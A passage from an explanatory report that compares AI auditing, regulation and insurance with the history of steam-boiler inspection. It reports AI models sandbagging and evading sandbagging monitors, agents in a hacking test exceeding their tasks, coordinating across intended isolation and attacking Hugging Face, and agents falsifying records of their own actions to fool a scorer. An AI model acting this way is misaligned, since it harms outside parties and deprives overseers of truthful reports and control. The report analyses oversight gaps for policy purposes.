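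With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model, by using a helper model to write many different openings for the faulty model to continue. Tools that looked inside the model raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models whose faults were relatively easy to find, but helped little or not at all on harder ones. Pushing the models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tried them alone, but the investigator failed to use it or could not distinguish it from noise.

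Even 58 per cent is generous, because the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every model tested also had a fault, so these success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report a fault in a sound model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives some evidence on false alarms. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, and a second team tried to identify which were sandbagging. In the first phase, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. A probe for deception correctly flagged one model but also gave false alarms, partly because the first team had taught models distracting habits such as double negatives. The second team found the probe's readings hard to calibrate and trust.

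An earlier audit was more encouraging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how several teams found a hidden objective that another group had trained into a model. Their success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

Developers already include readings of a model's internal activity in their reports. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internal activity showed signs of recognising them as transgressions. The company also found that the model did not always say so when it was aware of being evaluated. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's third-party summary of the report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29 per cent of the audit records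 for such unspoken suspicion. Readings like these can help Anthropic's own investigators find problems that a written transcript would not reveal.

AI test results are harder for an outsider to use as grounds for approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new worrying signs and compares the model with one the company had already judged to pose very low risk from misaligned behaviour. Readers can check some of the test scores behind such a verdict, but they have to trust the company's weighing of the evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier report, objects that the evaluating models came largely from the same family as the model under test. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions, much as a safety valve set by the boiler's own faulty gauge repeats the gauge's error.

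### What would make an internal reading acceptable

An outsider would need to know the method's error rates, measured on models whose condition the tester did not know. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and a method finds 58 per cent of such faults while giving false alarms on 10 per cent of sound models. The 10 per cent is an assumption, since the *AuditBench* figures don't include a false-alarm rate. Among 1,000 models, 50 have the fault and the method finds 29 of them, but it also flags 95 sound models, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings are right. A clean result lowers the chance of a hidden fault from 5 per cent to about 2.4 per cent, which is useful but hardly enough to certify a model.

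The trials would also have to include faults that arose in ordinary training, because planted ones may be easier or harder to find. But researchers know the right answer for certain only when they planted the fault themselves. Nobody can yet take a model apart to settle whether it had a hidden aim, whereas boiler inspectors could have a suspect seam cut out to see how much sound metal was left.

Finally, different teams would have to get similar readings from the same model, using a threshold for bad readings fixed in advance. They would also have to show that models with bad readings misbehave more often in use. Until they do, an alarming internal pattern could be harmless.

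Some developers also rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This is easier to read than activations, but it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, Astra could evade monitors built to detect such sandbagging. These adversarial tests show what Astra can do when asked, but they don't show that it does so in normal use.

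### What the Hugging Face breach showed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills when agents running on those models went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

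Many of the agents involved had tasks that were accidentally impossible. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had solved the task. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained some false entries, all on a small scale, whereas a boiler cannot alter an inspector's report.

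The breach weakens the usual distinction between a test and real use, because the agents did real damage during a test. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, so testing each agent separately could have missed the danger. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. One person's surprise is weak evidence, but it suggests that existing tests had not prepared specialists for such an incident.

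METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The findings are good evidence that such a failure can happen, but they don't show how often it does because they cover a single incident.

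OpenAI then built a test around the same kind of temptation, giving models extremely difficult hacking problems with a forbidden target nearby. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this did not prove Astra would respect every boundary. AISI's simulation supports the warning: Astra went after outside targets in 12 per cent of runs when its instructions did not mention the internet.

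AISI's result is also ambiguous. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked only because it worked out that nobody would be harmed. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers described parts of their real surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their instructions. A model that mistakes real use for a test can be dangerous even if it behaves well whenever it recognises that the consequences are real.

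### Could incident reports become a loss record?

A database of AI incidents compiled from press reports would have the same gaps as Hartford Steam Boiler's list of explosions. It also wouldn't show how many times people had used each model without trouble.

Developers could supply that number more easily than boiler owners could, because their systems record each use. Williams and colleagues calculated misbehaviour rates per 100,000 from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases. Their data left out business customers and OpenAI's coding product, and a flag from an automatic grader does not show that a loss occurred. If developers published such rates alongside confirmed harms, outsiders would have the start of a loss record for common faults. GPT-5.4's rates were often close to its predecessor's, which suggests that the record would still be of some use when a new model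 arrived.

A count of serious incidents would be of little use on its own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants investigators to establish, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. With those details, an evaluator could look for the same fault in earlier test results, as Hartford Steam Boiler could when a boiler it had inspected exploded. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

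The rule for counting incidents would matter even more for AI than it did for boilers. The Locomotive counted five boilers that burst together as five explosions. By that rule the Hugging Face breach could count as about 700 incidents, though a different rule would count it as one. Boilers in different towns had different plates, water and attendants, so their failures were largely separate evidence. The 700 agents were copies of a few models, working in the same test and exchanging messages, so they are much closer to one failure than to 700 for estimating how often such a breach will happen.

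## Who would inspect AI systems and accept the findings

Hartford Steam Boiler's customers had their boilers on their own premises, so the company could refuse a policy until its inspector had examined the boiler from the inside. A business that uses an AI model usually sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. Its insurer can test the replies, but only the developer can let anyone examine the model. In 2026 two American states passed laws on outside audits of AI, and six companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors. Neither the laws nor the promises specify how an auditor should test a model.

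### Who pays, who has access and who wants common rules

The deployer, the business that built the model into its own service, is often the first to pay for an AI error. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement fares. Whether a deployer can recover such a loss from the developer depends on their contract and on liability rules that courts have barely begun to apply to AI. Outsiders can suffer losses too, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

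The insurer's boiler inspector knew how to judge a boiler and could get into it, and his employer lost money if he was wrong. With AI, the skill, access and financial stake are split among different parties. Developers have full access to their models but gain from releasing them. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the skill, but they see an unreleased model only when a developer invites them, and they don't pay for a fault they miss. Deployers and insurers may have to pay for that fault, but they have the least access to the model.

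A government can force a developer to give inspectors access, but the US federal government has so far only asked. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, under a June order, the government requests access to advanced models a month before release. The period in an earlier draft was 90 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary and compares it to the testing commitments the Biden White House obtained in 2023. A month would still be much longer than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra.

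Boilermakers wanted uniform rules because a second state's rules could require thicker plate. An AI developer can offer the same model in every state, so a second audit law mainly adds fees and staff time. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. But Latham & Watkins (2026), in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, point out that Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from California and New York, which should limit the extra work.

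Deployers would probably gain more from uniform tests than developers would from uniform laws. A hospital choosing between two models can't compare their scores if they come from different test harnesses. A developer whose model looks best on its own harness has little reason to help the hospital. But a developer that already spends heavily on testing might want its rivals to bear the same expense, as boilermakers who drilled their rivet holes wanted theirs to.

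### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own rules

In July 2026, Illinois passed the strictest of the new state laws, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Its audit rule applies to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train a model. From 2028, each must hire a third party to conduct an independent audit every year. Levi and colleagues point out that the laws in California and New York do not go this far.

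The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. For comparison, the Brockton explosion killed 58 people and the Morewood Lake explosion killed 17.

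Each developer must write and publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, but the developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework.

Suppose one developer treats a model as dangerous once it solves 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and another sets its threshold at 20 per cent. If both have models that solve 40 per cent, only the second has to apply extra safeguards. Both can pass their audits, because each is checked against its own threshold. A boiler inspector working this way would check that the owner kept to a pressure limit chosen by the builder.

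The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, such standards cover how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and stays independent, but not how many attempts a model should have at a task or how to count cheating. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so Illinois audits could later use an agreed test procedure without a new law.

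The audit could still catch, for example, a developer that promised to repeat its tests after every major change but skipped them when it was in a hurry, because the auditor would have the internal records. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. A developer would find it harder to keep up a false public statement about compliance when an outsider reads its files every year.

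The penalties are small for companies of this size. The text engrossed by the Illinois General Assembly before final passage allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the Act gives injured people no new right to sue. A bad audit report might cost a developer more in lost customers than in fines.

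Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that one has happened. It is unclear whether an event like the Hugging Face breach would qualify. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, so it would probably qualify only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and have materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of the agents had written false entries in their records, but OpenAI would have had to decide whether those entries met these conditions.

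The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. From 2029 the state will publish anonymised totals each year. An insurer could learn from these how many incidents occurred, but probably not which model was involved or what went wrong.

### California: approving the auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that concern the auditors of AI systems but do not require audits. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set up a process for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show competence and propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency can suspend or terminate a designation for poor standards, conflicts of interest, weak cybersecurity or misleading reports.

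Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. If a model harms someone, a court may consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, but the audit does not decide the case.

Earlier versions of SB 813 were much closer to the boiler laws. A California State Assembly analysis describes a proposed state commission that would have published two sets of standards and procedures for assessing AI models, one to check legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. Legislators later dropped the commission, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

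The legislators had already dropped a larger reward for developers. Under an early draft, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. But it would also have made claims harder to win because a model had passed tests that miss many faults, so the legislators had good reason to remove it while the tests are this weak.

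Letting each auditor propose its own methods is practical because a method fixed by law in 2026 might not suit the models of 2028. But two approved auditors could test the same model differently and disagree, and a customer would not know which to believe. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups are the part of the law most like ASME's committee, and they could propose common tests. Their role under the law is to help identify standards, not to write a complete code.

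The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency has until January 2029 to set it up. After that, auditors must register before they conduct a covered audit in the state. SB 813 uses "covered audit" to mean an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a research group that only measures a model's hacking skill would probably not have to register.

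Auditors must pay a fee, supply information about themselves and sign their reports. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. California's boiler inspectors had to pass an examination before the state would accept their reports, but the digest mentions no examination for auditors.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the Chamber's witness argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that registering auditors without them would encourage poor audits and create distrust. A supporter compared registered auditors to the accountants who check financial statements. The Chamber has a point, because a registration number could make a weak test look official. But a register can expose an auditor who hides a conflict of interest, even before anyone agrees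 on the best test.

### The European Union and the White House

Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either when a developer's documents are not enough to show compliance or to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or by other means, including the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for fines on developers of these models.

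The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It contains no protocol, so this duty depends on somebody else writing one. A boiler law worded this way would have required owners to follow the best current code before ASME had published one.

The newest American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to control its own models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for overseeing the results.

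Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later write into law. ASME's rules also began as a private standard, but the ASME committee included insurers, users and teachers as well as manufacturers. The accord's six signatories all make AI models or the chips that run them.

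The accord also leaves out some large companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. It describes the agreement as one page long and not legally enforceable.

| Measure | Does a developer have to undergo an audit or test? | Does it fix a test procedure? |
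|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No. The auditor checks compliance with the Act and the developer's framework |
| California SB 813 | No | No. Each auditor proposes its methods |
| California AB 1405 | No | None in the official digest |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must test them, and the Commission may test too | It requires standardised protocols but does not supply them |
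| White House accord | The signatories promise an outside audit or evaluation | No. They will meet to develop standards |

### Who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest bribery, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to report favorably, and a developer unhappy with one report can hire a different auditor for the next. The Act has no equivalent of California's old rule that insurers must report every boiler they refused to insure, which made it harder for owners to seek a more lenient insurer after a bad inspection.

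Publication provides some protection. The developer must publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days of receiving it, and the report must explain the audit's methods and list the audit staff and their conflicts of interest. Anyone who compared successive reports could therefore see whether the developer had changed auditors after a critical one.

The limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit became weaker as California's AB 1405 went through the legislature. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. According to the digest, the final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. An auditor could therefore approve a company's controls in June and apply to work there in July, unless another independence rule prevented it.

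An auditor needs access as much as independence. The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. But the Act doesn't expressly mention the model, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests might first have to argue that the tests were necessary. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits have a sound purpose, since a stolen model could be dangerous, but they make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

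California's boiler commission received the inspector's report and could send its own inspector to repeat the measurements. An Illinois official who doubts an AI audit can ask for the report, but the state normally gets a redacted copy. Redactions to protect trade secrets or security may remove the details the official needs to judge the audit.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go further and let outside evaluators work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could notice problems during training and see changes that an annual audit would miss, such as the always-on agents that OpenAI added to Astra's report within weeks. The 1914 Code gave boiler buyers a similar advantage by letting their inspector into the steel mill while it worked on their order, but the buyer employed that inspector and could refuse the plate.

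Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which requires less because occasional visits by an external auditor could satisfy it. The value of the pledges depends on terms such as whether the evaluator can publish without the company's consent and has secure funding. An embedded evaluator would have more time than the six days METR had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, but the company might still control what went into the report. Long contact with the staff could also make the evaluator reluctant to embarrass them.

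### What insurers offer and exclude

Insurers have started to sell cover for AI, but some are also removing it from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard wordings for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for use from January 2026. One lets an insurer stop covering injury and property damage arising from generative AI under a business's general liability policy. A narrower one excludes only claims such as defamation and copyright infringement in advertising. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion that removes almost any claim connected with the use of AI from policies that protect directors and professionals.

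An insurer that excludes a loss has no financial reason to prevent it. Exclusions may still lead to inspections indirectly, because a business that discovers it has no cover may look for a specialist policy that includes an inspection. Or the business may carry the risk itself, as most American railroads did with their locomotive boilers.

In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model before agreeing to insure it. This is close to Hartford Steam Boiler's original arrangement, on a small scale. The policy insures against a fall in measured performance, so the insurer and its customer have to agree on a test in advance, even if nobody else uses it.

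### The case for starting with imperfect tests

Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang argue in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers, auditors and standards can improve one another. An insurer pays for failures, so it wants its customers to follow standards that prevent them, and it needs audits to check whether they do. The claims it pays then show where the standards are wrong. On this view, people can start with a poor test and use the losses to improve it. The three founded a company that sells AI audits and insurance, so they would profit if the argument persuaded people.

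AI testing also has an economic advantage over boiler inspection, because an insurer can spread the cost of one test across every customer using the same model. Hartford Steam Boiler could not do this, because its inspector had to visit every boiler. Suppose a thorough test of a model costs $300,000 a year and an insurer covers one business for up to $10 million. The test pays for itself in saved claims only if it lowers the yearly chance of a full claim by more than 3 percentage points. If the insurer has 500 such customers using the same model, the test costs $600 per customer and has to lower each one's chance of a full claim by only 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000.

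### Why insurance may be a weak regulator

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that experience with cybersecurity insurance gives little reason to expect insurers to make AI safe. Cyber insurers have often relied on questionnaires instead of inspecting their customers' systems, and they have struggled to learn which precautions reduce losses. An insurer that requires a costly inspection can lose the customer to one that requires only a questionnaire. British boiler insurers faced the same pressure in the 1860s, when some with little at stake did not think an inspection worthwhile.

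Testing is cheap when 500 customers use the same model, but a serious fault in that model could lead all 500 to claim in the same week, for a total of $5 billion. Boilers mostly exploded one at a time, so an insurer could pay each claim out of premiums and learn something before the next. An AI insurer might have many years with few claims and then a loss that bankrupts it. Excluding AI from coverage is a sensible response to that prospect, so insurers may withdraw from the risks where inspection matters most.

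Even an insurer that stays in the market bears only part of the loss from a disaster. If a policy pays at most $50 million and the model causes $1 billion of damage, Illinois's threshold for catastrophic harm, the insurer pays 5 per cent and has little reason to spend money on preventing the rest.

### What the boiler dates support

Hartford Steam Boiler began inspecting in 1866, 48 years before the 1914 Code. Its inspectors had hammers, test gauges and water pumps but no agreed rules for using them, yet they found dangerous boilers from the start. Through these inspections, the company also gained the experience to draw up its own standards in 1888 and to advise ASME's committee. It would have missed both benefits if it had waited for an agreed code, so this history supports Kvist, Dattani and Wang's advice to begin early.

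The history of boiler insurance gives less support to the idea that insurers will produce good standards by themselves. Hartford Steam Boiler set standards in 1888 but still accepted the lap-seamed boiler that later exploded at Brockton. By 1897 the company understood the danger of lap seams, but builders kept making them and customers kept using them. A general restriction on their use in new boilers came only after the disasters at Brockton and Lynn, through rules that builders had helped to write and states could enforce.

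For AI, insurers therefore look most useful where losses are frequent and limited, such as when chatbots misquote prices or agents leak customer data. Claims would arrive fast enough to show whether inspections were helping. For rare catastrophes, an insurer would learn too late whether inspections worked and would cover too little of the loss, so the pressure to inspect has to come from laws like the one in Illinois. Auditors would also need enough access to test the model, not just read the developer's files.

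AI could take more or less time than the 48 years boilers took. Developers can collect more records of their models in a day than Hartford Steam Boiler collected of its boilers in a year, which should shorten the process. But boilers of the same design stayed in service for decades, so what an insurer learned from one explosion applied to thousands of other boilers. An AI insurer may have only a few months of claims before its customers switch to a new model. Lessons about how a business connects a model to its bank account or customer records would probably stay useful longer than lessons about the model itself.
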